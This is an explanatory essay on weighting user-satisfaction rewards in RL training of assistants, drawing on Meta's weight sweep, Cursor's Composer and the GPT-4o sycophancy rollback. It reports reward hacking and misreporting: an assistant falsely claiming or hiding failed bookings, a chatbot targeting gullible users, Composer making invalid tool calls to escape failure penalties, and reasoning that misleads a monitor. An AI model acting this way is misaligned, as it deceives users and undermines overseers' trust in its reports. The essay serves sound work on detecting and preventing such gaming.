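A weight sweep trains several copies of a model that differ only in one weight. Meta's sweep is the most informative example for user satisfaction, because Han and colleagues followed it with a live test. They started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained each copy for about 10,000 steps. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and training used the best one, with a penalty on drift from the starting model. All three copies weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts, which Meta calls "Love", was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

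Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Replies ending in a follow-up question | | About half the baseline | About half the baseline |

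Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

Han and colleagues judged the weight of 0.1 a healthy balance. It brought a clear gain in hearts for a small loss of helpfulness. At 0.3, the model sometimes output a goodbye turn after turn, even to a user typing gibberish. They did not see this repetition at 0.1, although "bye" became more common. Returns also seem to diminish as the weight rises. Moving from 0 to 0.1 gained 2.4 percentage points in hearts for each point of helpfulness lost, while moving from 0.1 to 0.3 gained only 1.5.

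Much of the damage had arguably already happened at a weight of 0.1. At that weight, the moderate version got about a third of the aggressive version's gain in hearts but about three-fifths of its increase in "bye". Per million messages, it got 97 more hearts and 12,800 more replies containing "bye". Its safety scores also fell nearly as much as the aggressive version's. Meta tested no weights between 0 and 0.1, so 0.03 or 0.05 might have been better.

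The gain in hearts at 0.1 is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned whole users to each version, and one user can send many prompts. Allowing for this would probably widen the interval, which could then include zero. The 28% gain is much more certain, with an interval from about 19% to 37%.

The 4% fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret because the scores have no fixed zero. Meta trained its helpfulness model on comparisons between replies, and adding the same number to every score leaves those comparisons unchanged. A fall from 2.00 to 1.92 is 4%, but after adding 10 to both scores it is less than 1%. The share of prompts on which people prefer the baseline's reply would be a more useful measure. Some of the fall may also come from helpfulness having a smaller share of the weight, rather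 than from conflict with the other objectives. Han and colleagues describe the weights as dividing up an optimization budget, and helpfulness has 70% of the total in the baseline, 64% in the moderate version and 54% in the aggressive one.

Two other signs, the extra goodbyes and the lost follow-up questions, are less alarming than they look. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. At that rate, the extra goodbyes would account for only one or two points of the 9.7% gain and two or three of the 28%, so most of each gain came from something else, probably the warmer tone. The lost follow-up questions include filler such as "How can I help you further?", which many users won't miss. Losing follow-up questions would do more harm in a travel assistant, which may end a reply by asking which airport the customer wants.

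The sweep is strong evidence against a weight of 0.3 and weaker evidence for 0.1. A developer repeating it should include several smaller weights and have people rate the replies.

Han and colleagues propose replacing the sum with a condition, so that predicted hearts count only when the helpfulness score is high. They expect the helpfulness model to give a goodbye a high score when the user is ready to leave and a low score in the middle of a conversation. They haven't tested this. It would also require changing their setup, which gives each reward model its own prompts, so that both models score the same reply. Some questions are easier to answer helpfully than others, so a single threshold would be too strict for some prompts and too lax for others. The developer could instead require each reply to score at least as high as the baseline model's typical reply to the same prompt.

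### Choosing weights without a sweep

Asking people how much of one goal they would trade for another is much cheaper than training 25 models. Suppose an airline manager considers two results equally good: 80 bookings from 100 conversations with an average satisfaction of 0.7, and 75 bookings with an average of 0.8. A rise of 0.05 in the success rate is then worth as much as a rise of 0.1 in satisfaction, so success should have twice the weight. The developer should repeat the question at other levels of success and satisfaction. If the manager would not accept fewer than 60 bookings however much satisfaction rose, the airline needs a floor on success as well as a weight.

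Stated rates apply to raw scores, so the developer needs to convert them for GDPO, which can be done roughly by multiplying each weight by its signal's typical standard deviation. With typical standard deviations of 0.5 for success and 0.29 for satisfaction, weights of 1 and 0.5 become 0.5 and about 0.15.

Experts can also set the weights directly, as Ye and colleagues did for the accuracy, coverage and writing quality of captions. This is quick, and the weights are easy to audit, but an expert who knows what makes a good caption may not know how a weight will affect training. The effective weight of satisfaction can be many times its nominal weight, so the developer should measure it early in the first run and correct it.

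SAW, the method from He and colleagues that recalculates the weights for every batch, removes some of this guesswork. It gives reward k the weight

ωₖ = CVₖ / (CV₁ + CV₂ + … + CVₙ)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is a reward's standard deviation in the batch divided by its mean. In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, SAW raised a combined score for quality and conciseness from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The same model judge supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's tastes. Lu and colleagues' method, which sets weights by comparing the training gradients of the different rewards, did about as well but made each training step take more than two and a half times as long.

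SAW gives satisfaction more weight as the assistant gets better at booking, which is awkward for a developer who distrusts the satisfaction score. The table shows this increase, assuming satisfaction has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 throughout training. The last column multiplies SAW's weights by fixed priorities of 0.9 for success and 0.1 for satisfaction.

| Pass rate | Satisfaction's share of the weight | Share with fixed priorities |
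|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 4% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 98% | 70% | 21% |

At a 98% pass rate, He and colleagues would say that the model has little left to learn from the success reward, which is reasonable when both rewards are trustworthy. But satisfaction's influence then grows just as the success check stops distinguishing between replies, which is a problem if satisfaction is the easier reward to game. Fixed priorities slow this shift but don't stop it.

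SAW is a poor fit for rare safety violations. He and colleagues shift any reward that can be negative so that its minimum is about zero. If 1% of replies disclose someone's data, the shifted safety reward has a mean of 0.99 and a CV of about 0.1, less than a third of satisfaction's 0.33. Fewer disclosures would lower the CV further. If disclosures were instead scored 1 and all other replies 0, the mean would be 0.01 and the CV about 10. He and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant to the scores changes the CV, and they tested only pairs of rewards, none of which measured safety. A floor with its own multiplier is a better way to adjust the penalty for a violation.

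A different approach limits how far training may push a score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use constrained reinforcement learning to keep each reward model's score from passing the point after which higher scores go with worse evaluations. For the travel assistant, the developer could save copies of the policy during training and have people rate conversations from each. If ratings improve until average predicted satisfaction reaches 0.70 and then decline, 0.70 becomes the ceiling. Moskovitz and colleagues found that these points depend on how the reward models correlate, so a ceiling measured with one set of rewards may be wrong after the developer adds another reward.

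A ceiling addresses Meta's problem more directly than a smaller weight does, because it stops the policy from optimizing for hearts once they diverge from human judgment, while a smaller weight only slows that optimization. But the ceiling applies to an average, so a policy can stay below it while heavily flattering some users. It also needs human ratings that are more reliable than the score they are meant to limit.

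### When to introduce satisfaction

A developer can also limit a satisfaction reward by using it for only part of training. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Meta, by contrast, trained its chatbot on predicted hearts alongside the other rewards.

If satisfaction is added late in training, the travel assistant already books most flights correctly, so satisfaction mainly affects how it handles a successful booking and interferes less with learning to book. The drawback is that groups tied on success are most common at that stage. Under GRPO, a small weight doesn't limit satisfaction's influence in those groups, so the limit has to come from the number of training steps.

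That number therefore needs to be chosen as carefully as a weight. DeepSeek's 400 steps suited one model and one set of rewards, so another developer shouldn't copy the figure. It is safer to save the model about every 50 steps after adding satisfaction to the objective, and to keep the last version before human ratings or task success begin to fall. Failed bookings need a gate from the first of those steps, because a few hundred updates may be enough to teach the model a habit of making false claims.

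### Who should decide

Engineers can work out what a set of weights implies, but they have no special authority to decide how many bookings a privacy breach is worth. The published rankings suggest dividing the decisions by who bears the consequences. Neither the airline nor the customer should be able to relax the protection of other passengers' privacy, because neither would suffer from a disclosure as those passengers would. The airline can decide how much satisfaction to give up for an extra booking, and the customer decides how much a trip may cost.

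A training weight applies to every customer, so it can't encode preferences that differ between customers. The $4,000 cap belongs in the customer's instructions, and training should teach the assistant to respect whatever cap it receives. Similarly, an airline that wants a more formal tone can ask for one in its instructions without retraining the model.

Users' reactions are better evidence of how they want the assistant to talk than of which rules it may break. Han and colleagues argue for giving users more say through their reactions, because expert annotators follow guidelines that developers wrote, and their judgments may not match what everyday users want. But heart reactions are rare and come mostly from a few kinds of conversation. People who never see the conversation, such as a passenger whose itinerary leaks, can't react to it.

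Public consultation reaches people who never press a feedback button. Microsoft spoke to academics and business partners, held focus groups with members of the public and opened its draft to comments for six weeks. One question was whether concepts such as "human flourishing" are concrete enough to evaluate. Consultations would be more useful for setting weights and limits if they also presented specific trade-offs, such as how many customers an airline may wrongly refuse in order to prevent one disclosure. The company would still make the final choice, but it could publish its chosen ratio and reasons so that outsiders could check whether the trained model's behavior matches that ratio.

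For the travel assistant, these decisions might come out as follows.

| Requirement | Suitable form | Number to set | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the right flight | Weight | 1, as the unit for the other weights | The check's false passes and false failures, measured again as the policy improves |
| Keep other passengers' data private | Precondition, backed by restricted access | A penalty larger than anything a reply can earn | Labeled disclosures, including indirect ones, and a long run of clean test conversations |
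| Tell the truth about failed bookings | Precondition, with a small reward for an honest report | The size of that reward | Booking logs and the share of false claims the check catches |
| Stay within the customer's budget | Precondition | The customer's own figure | Payment records |
| Avoid needless refusals | Floor | The highest acceptable rate among legitimate requests | Labeled legitimate requests and the refusal detector's error rate |
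| Ask a sensible number of questions | Gate with a lower and an upper limit | Both limits, by type of request | Wrong bookings and abandoned conversations at each number of questions |
| Be pleasant | Weight that counts only after success | The weight, a ceiling and the number of training steps | A sweep that includes zero, human ratings and a live test |

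## Testing for gaming before and after release

A policy can raise the combined reward by gaming a single term, so a higher total doesn't mean a better assistant. Suppose the airline trains two copies of its travel assistant on the same prompts for the same number of steps, one with a satisfaction weight of 0.5 and the other with a satisfaction weight of zero. It then scores both with the full objective, which weights success at 1, satisfaction at 0.5 and disclosures at 2. The results are invented.

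| Measure | Trained with satisfaction at 0 | Trained with satisfaction at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined reward | 1.046 | 1.086 |
| Correct bookings | 80% | 78% |
| Average predicted satisfaction | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Conversations with a disclosure | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| False claims after a booking error | 1% | 30% |
| Customers satisfied after the trip | 74% | 70% |

The second copy scores higher on the combined reward. Listing the signals separately shows that the whole gain came from predicted satisfaction, while bookings got slightly worse. The last two rows measure things neither copy was rewarded for, and those results are the strongest reason not to release the second copy.

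### What to compare

The airline needs the copy trained at zero weight because the success check and the safety cost also change the model. If it compared the finished assistant only with the starting model, it couldn't tell which signal had caused the false claims. Meta's sweep included a zero-weight baseline, so Han and colleagues could trace the extra "bye" replies to predicted hearts. Results also vary randomly between training runs, so the airline should repeat each run a few times before it attributes a small difference to the weight.

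At least one measure of satisfaction has to be kept out of training. If the same reward model supplies both the training reward and the test score, a phrase that earns an undeserved high score in training will earn one in the test too. For this measure, the airline could survey customers after their trips, ask people to read transcripts, or use a reward model built from different data.

Simulated customers used for testing also need to differ from those used in training. *TherapyGym* (2026) trained a therapy chatbot with one patient simulator, then tested it with two others, running 20 sessions for each pairing of model and simulator. The trained chatbot's average score for handling feedback was 0.72 with both simulators, compared with 0.14 and 0.07 for the untrained one. The improvement therefore wasn't limited to the simulator used in training, but as *TherapyGym* acknowledges, it doesn't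 establish that real patients would benefit.

Testers also need to split results by user group and type of request, because an overall average can hide harm to a minority, as an average safety limit can. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on questions of public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether people's beliefs and choices change. An airline also needs both measurements, because a customer may give up on a trip for good reasons, and an assistant that tries to talk customers out of booking is a problem even if most of them ignore it.

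### How many conversations a rare violation needs

If violations occur independently at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a clean test:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 conversations without a violation. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. A fault that reached 1 in 10,000 of them would still have affected 50,000 people.

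The number grows quickly when the test is less than ideal.

| Test result | Conversations needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| No violations | 30,000 |
| One violation | 47,000 |
| Two violations | 63,000 |
| None detected, by a check that catches half of them | 60,000 |
| None detected, by a check that catches one in ten | 300,000 |
| No violations among a group that makes up 2% of a random sample | 1,500,000 |

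Before the test starts, the developer has to fix the number of conversations and the number of violations allowed. Otherwise it could keep adding conversations until the result happened to look good. The formula also assumes independent trials, so ten conversations with each of 3,000 customers provide less evidence than one conversation with each of 30,000 customers.

Even a model that meets the limit can easily fail a test that requires zero violations in 30,000. If its true violation rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has a 78% chance of producing at least one violation during the test. To avoid rejecting such models, a developer needs a larger test that allows a few violations.

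Comparing two models takes even more data. The airline needs about 2,300 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false-claim rate of 1% from one of 2% at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 235,000 per model if the rates are 1 and 2 in 10,000.

Testing takes far fewer conversations if the airline provokes the situation in which the violation occurs. Suppose 1% of its conversations run into a booking error, and false claims of success occur only after such errors. A random sample of 30,000 conversations then contains about 300 with an error. The airline can get the same information by making a copy of its booking system fail 300 times. If the assistant never falsely claims success in those tests, its false-claim rate after an error is probably below 1%, or below 1 in 10,000 over all conversations. Similarly, the airline can test a small group of customers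 with 30,000 conversations instead of 1.5 million if it samples that group directly.

### The assistant that hid failed bookings

Even a large sample will miss gaming if it leaves out the users or situations that trigger it. Williams and colleagues showed this in an experiment with four settings. In one, an assistant learned to hide booking errors. In the others, a chatbot acted as a therapist, advised people considering something harmful, or discussed politics.

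In the booking setting, a second copy of the same small Llama model played the customer and rated the assistant's messages from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The assistant had gone through safety training and was almost entirely well behaved at first, apart from some of its advice on harmful actions. Within a few rounds of training on these ratings, it was behaving harmfully in every setting.

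The therapy setting tested whether a model would single out particular users. Some simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging habits such as gambling or drug use, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot had notes about each user's character, which gave clues about which kind of user it was talking to. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

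The chatbot could learn to target gullible users without being told who they were. In one variation, the only clue was a favorite color, red for gullible users and blue for the others, and the chatbot learned the harmful behavior even faster. In another, half the users were gullible and both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from what they wrote later. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and in 20% of conversations with the others, whose own feedback had never rewarded the behavior.

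Standard benchmarks missed most of this. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with 1,070 quiz questions and 210 pieces of work to critique, each in several versions. They also measured toxicity in 25 completions of each of 400 unfinished sentences. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as before training, and the therapy chatbot trained with 2% of users open to influence showed no difference.

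More benchmark questions of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the benchmarks included no one from the 2%. Test conversations with about 150 users drawn from the training population would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such person. For the travel assistant, the tests should include customers who trust every answer, customers in a hurry and customers who never open the confirmation email, and the airline should report the results for each group.

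### Why safety data and filters fell short

In one attempt to prevent the harm, Williams and colleagues mixed publicly available safety data into each round of training in the therapy setting. This data made up as much as 75% of the total. The chatbot's harmful behavior fell only a little, but its benchmark scores improved. A developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

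They also used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations, which removed them from the training data. They tried giving GPT-4o-mini a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and in another version they trained the original model against vetoed replies. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best.

The filter that screened the booking assistant's training conversations had access to the tool's error messages. Its instructions explained that customers could not see these messages and that hiding an error was deceptive. The filter stopped the assistant from learning to claim falsely that a booking had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer customers away from booking at all. The filter often let these conversations through, and training reinforced the behavior because the conversations earned good ratings.

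An airline that tests only for false claims would make the same mistake. The table shows the results of two tests on the replies that Williams and colleagues observed after a booking error.

| Reply | Does it claim success? | Does the customer learn that the booking failed? |
|---|---|---|
| "Your flight is booked" | Yes | No |
| Questions whether the trip is a good idea | No | No |
| Asks for more details, as if it had never tried to book | No | No |
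| Reports the error | No | Yes |

Only the last column separates the honest reply from all three evasions. A test of what the customer ends up knowing is harder to game than a test for one kind of lie, because the assistant has to tell the truth to pass it.

### How far the simulations reach

Besides using simulated users, these experiments were unrealistic in that the booking tool always failed and language models judged much of the harm. Williams and colleagues respond that only a small minority of real users would have to give feedback of this kind. That is a fair defense of the targeting result, but it doesn't establish how large the minority is or how strongly its feedback would pull against a success check and a safety cost. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to produce much more harm than it did with one or two turns.

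Williams and colleagues also found similar harm after training three Gemma models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to one small Llama model. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, reused the training recipe with rewards that did not come from user feedback. They rewarded a Llama model for behavior such as complying with harmful requests, then instructed it to do the opposite. As training went on, the model ignored the instructions more often and wrote reasoning that justified doing so.

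That reasoning also misled a small monitor, a second model that checks for violations. In a growing number of cases, the monitor flagged a violation when given only the final answer but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. A more capable monitor made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases. Developers who use a small monitor should therefore run it both with and without the reasoning and have a person review cases where the verdicts differ.

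Williams and colleagues cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study with human evaluators, as evidence that the effect extends beyond simulations, but that evidence has also weakened. The study reported that training made a model better at convincing people its answers were right without making the answers better. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a reanalysis in ICLR Blogposts that Carroll advised, found that the software had cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward model never received the passages at all.

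With the full passages and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. The reanalysis covered only one of the study's settings and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. It also concerned paid evaluators' preferences, so it doesn't contradict the booking result. But it removes the best evidence that people had reacted as the simulated users did. It also suggests that the airline's own tests should check whether the assistant had the information it needed, because a model that can't find the right answer may only be able to improve its score by becoming more persuasive.

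### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, avoids simulated users by training its Composer models partly on the behavior of real ones. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, dated March 2026 by Daily Dose of DS) describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs its test suites and releases the new version if they show no significant decline.

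The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 in live tests on three measures:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The assistant's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three improved, and unlike a predicted thumbs-up, an edit that survives in the code is a sign that the work was useful. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates, so it's hard to judge how reliable or large the improvements were.

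The share of edits that users keep can also rise when the assistant does less useful work. Suppose users make 100 requests, of which 80 are easy and 20 are risky, and they keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the risky ones. They keep 80 of 100 edits, or 80%. If the assistant avoids half of the risky requests, users keep 76 of 90 edits, or 84%. Dividing kept edits by requests instead of by edits would show the decline, from 80% to 76%.

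Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions instead. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking more of them. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate of edits. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether this behavior affected the live results.

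Composer also exploited a gap in the data. To read files or run commands, it has to call software tools in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty for failure. A plausible explanation is that training made failures with valid calls less likely but did not discourage invalid calls, so these became a growing share of its attempts. Cursor fixed this by keeping such examples and treating them as failures.

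An airline could create the same loophole by dropping conversations that time out or end without a booking attempt. It should track how many conversations it discards for each type of request, along with the number of booking attempts and clarifying questions. A sudden change in any of these counts can reveal gaming even when the reward looks good.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking riskier but also harder to get away with, since real users are trying to get something done and will complain if the model cheats. The argument is more convincing for code than for travel. A programmer can often run the code and see that it fails, and Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A customer who is falsely told that a flight is booked may be happy with the service for weeks and only discover the problem at the airport.

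### Testing specific habits

A general test of coding ability might not show that Composer had started asking too many questions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate tests for such habits. In one, the model gets questions it should answer without editing any code. In others, it gets ambiguous requests or is interrupted halfway through a task. The travel assistant could have matching tests in which a customer only wants to know a price, leaves out the date, or changes the destination after the assistant has started booking.

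Cursor also watches for new unwanted behaviors during training and adds rewards to correct them. Composer 2 began writing long trains of thought in code comments and, separately, stopped using any tool except the command line. Cursor omits GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation because of its effect on tied groups. This gives the earlier algebra some support from a commercial training run.

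Some faults are too small for the final reward to correct. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, one bad call in a task with hundreds of tool calls barely changes the total reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a reminder of which tools exist, measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities, and trains the model, for that turn only, toward what it would have done with the hint. A single false statement in a long conversation with the travel assistant could also have little effect on the total, so the tests should count individual false statements as well as score whole conversations.

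The tests also have to resemble real use. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes detect when it is in an artificial environment and then tries tricks to earn more reward. Cursor therefore runs its tests through a copy of the production system. In the airline's tests, an obviously fake customer name or a booking system that always fails might change the assistant's behavior, so some of the 300 provoked errors should occur in otherwise ordinary conversations.

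Frequent releases make rare violations harder to rule out. A company that released a new version every five hours and tested each one for violations that occur in 1 in 10,000 conversations would need more than 140,000 test conversations a day. It would be more practical for an airline to release less often or test each version against a permanent set of provoked failures.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of this kind occurred despite good test results. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

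The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the influence of the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

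Changes with small effects on their own can have a large effect together. Suppose a model flatters users in 1% of replies, and each of three changes triples the odds of flattery. One change alone raises the rate to 2.9%, or from 3 to about 9 replies in a test of 300. All three together multiply the odds by 27 and raise the rate to 21%. This invented example illustrates why a developer has to test the combined model. Three changes have only eight combinations, so the developer can train a small model on each to see which changes interact. If that is too expensive, the developer can start with the full update and remove one change at a time.

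The combined model generally looked good in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users. In a live trial, the small number of people who tried the model seemed to like it.

The live trial was a weak check on this change. OpenAI's live trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. The new reward came from the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would do well in both training and the trial. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

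Some of the expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, although they had not been asked to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarizes a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By that account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled it after trials showed that users kept coming back.

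The release began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, ChatGPT's standing instructions, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Keeping the old model ready to redeploy limited the damage to a few days, and the airline should keep its previous model ready too.

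### What the missing weights leave open

OpenAI never published the weights, so the episode can't show how large a satisfaction weight is safe. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* states that the company "applied heavier weights on user satisfaction metrics", but OpenAI's account doesn't support this. OpenAI said that it added a signal, but didn't say that the signal had a large weight or that anyone raised an existing weight. Adding any new term reduces the primary reward's share of the total.

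It is unclear from the account how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without it, so nobody outside the company can tell whether removing it would have prevented the problem. The method for combining the rewards is also unknown. The case is equally consistent with a small satisfaction term dominating the objective, a large term doing so, or an interaction in which feedback played only a minor part.

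### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliable behavior as reasons to block a launch, even when live trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and add tests for sycophancy.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports results from such tests. On a fixed set of conversations, where lower scores mean less sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052. In early live trials, sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These trials improve on the tests OpenAI used to approve the April update, both by measuring real traffic and by splitting the results by group.

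However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader produced the test results, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the grader. The live figures have the same weakness unless a different grader or human readers produced them. The percentages are also relative, so a 69% reduction leaves 3.1% of replies sycophantic if the original rate was 10%, but 0.31% if it was 1%.

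OpenAI acknowledges that emotional dependence on the chatbot is harder to measure, partly because it appears to be rare. Two months later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test set for emotional reliance. The company also reported working with more than 170 mental health experts and reducing the share of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. Like provoked booking errors, a purpose-built test set avoids the sample-size problem.

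OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning model on situations much like the failed booking. It gave the model tasks that it could not complete, some with tools that were switched off or returned error codes, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. In a test with broken browsing tools, the model was deceptive in 11% of responses, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3. When a question referred to a missing image, the rate was 9%, compared with 87% for o3.

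These are large improvements on the same behavior that Williams and colleagues' assistant learned, and they suggest that rewarding honest reports of failure can work in a commercial model. But the two models differed in many other ways, and the tests resembled the training tasks. The airline can make its test stricter by leaving some types of failure out of training. It could train the assistant on error codes and timeouts, then test it on a booking system that returns a confirmation number for the wrong flight.
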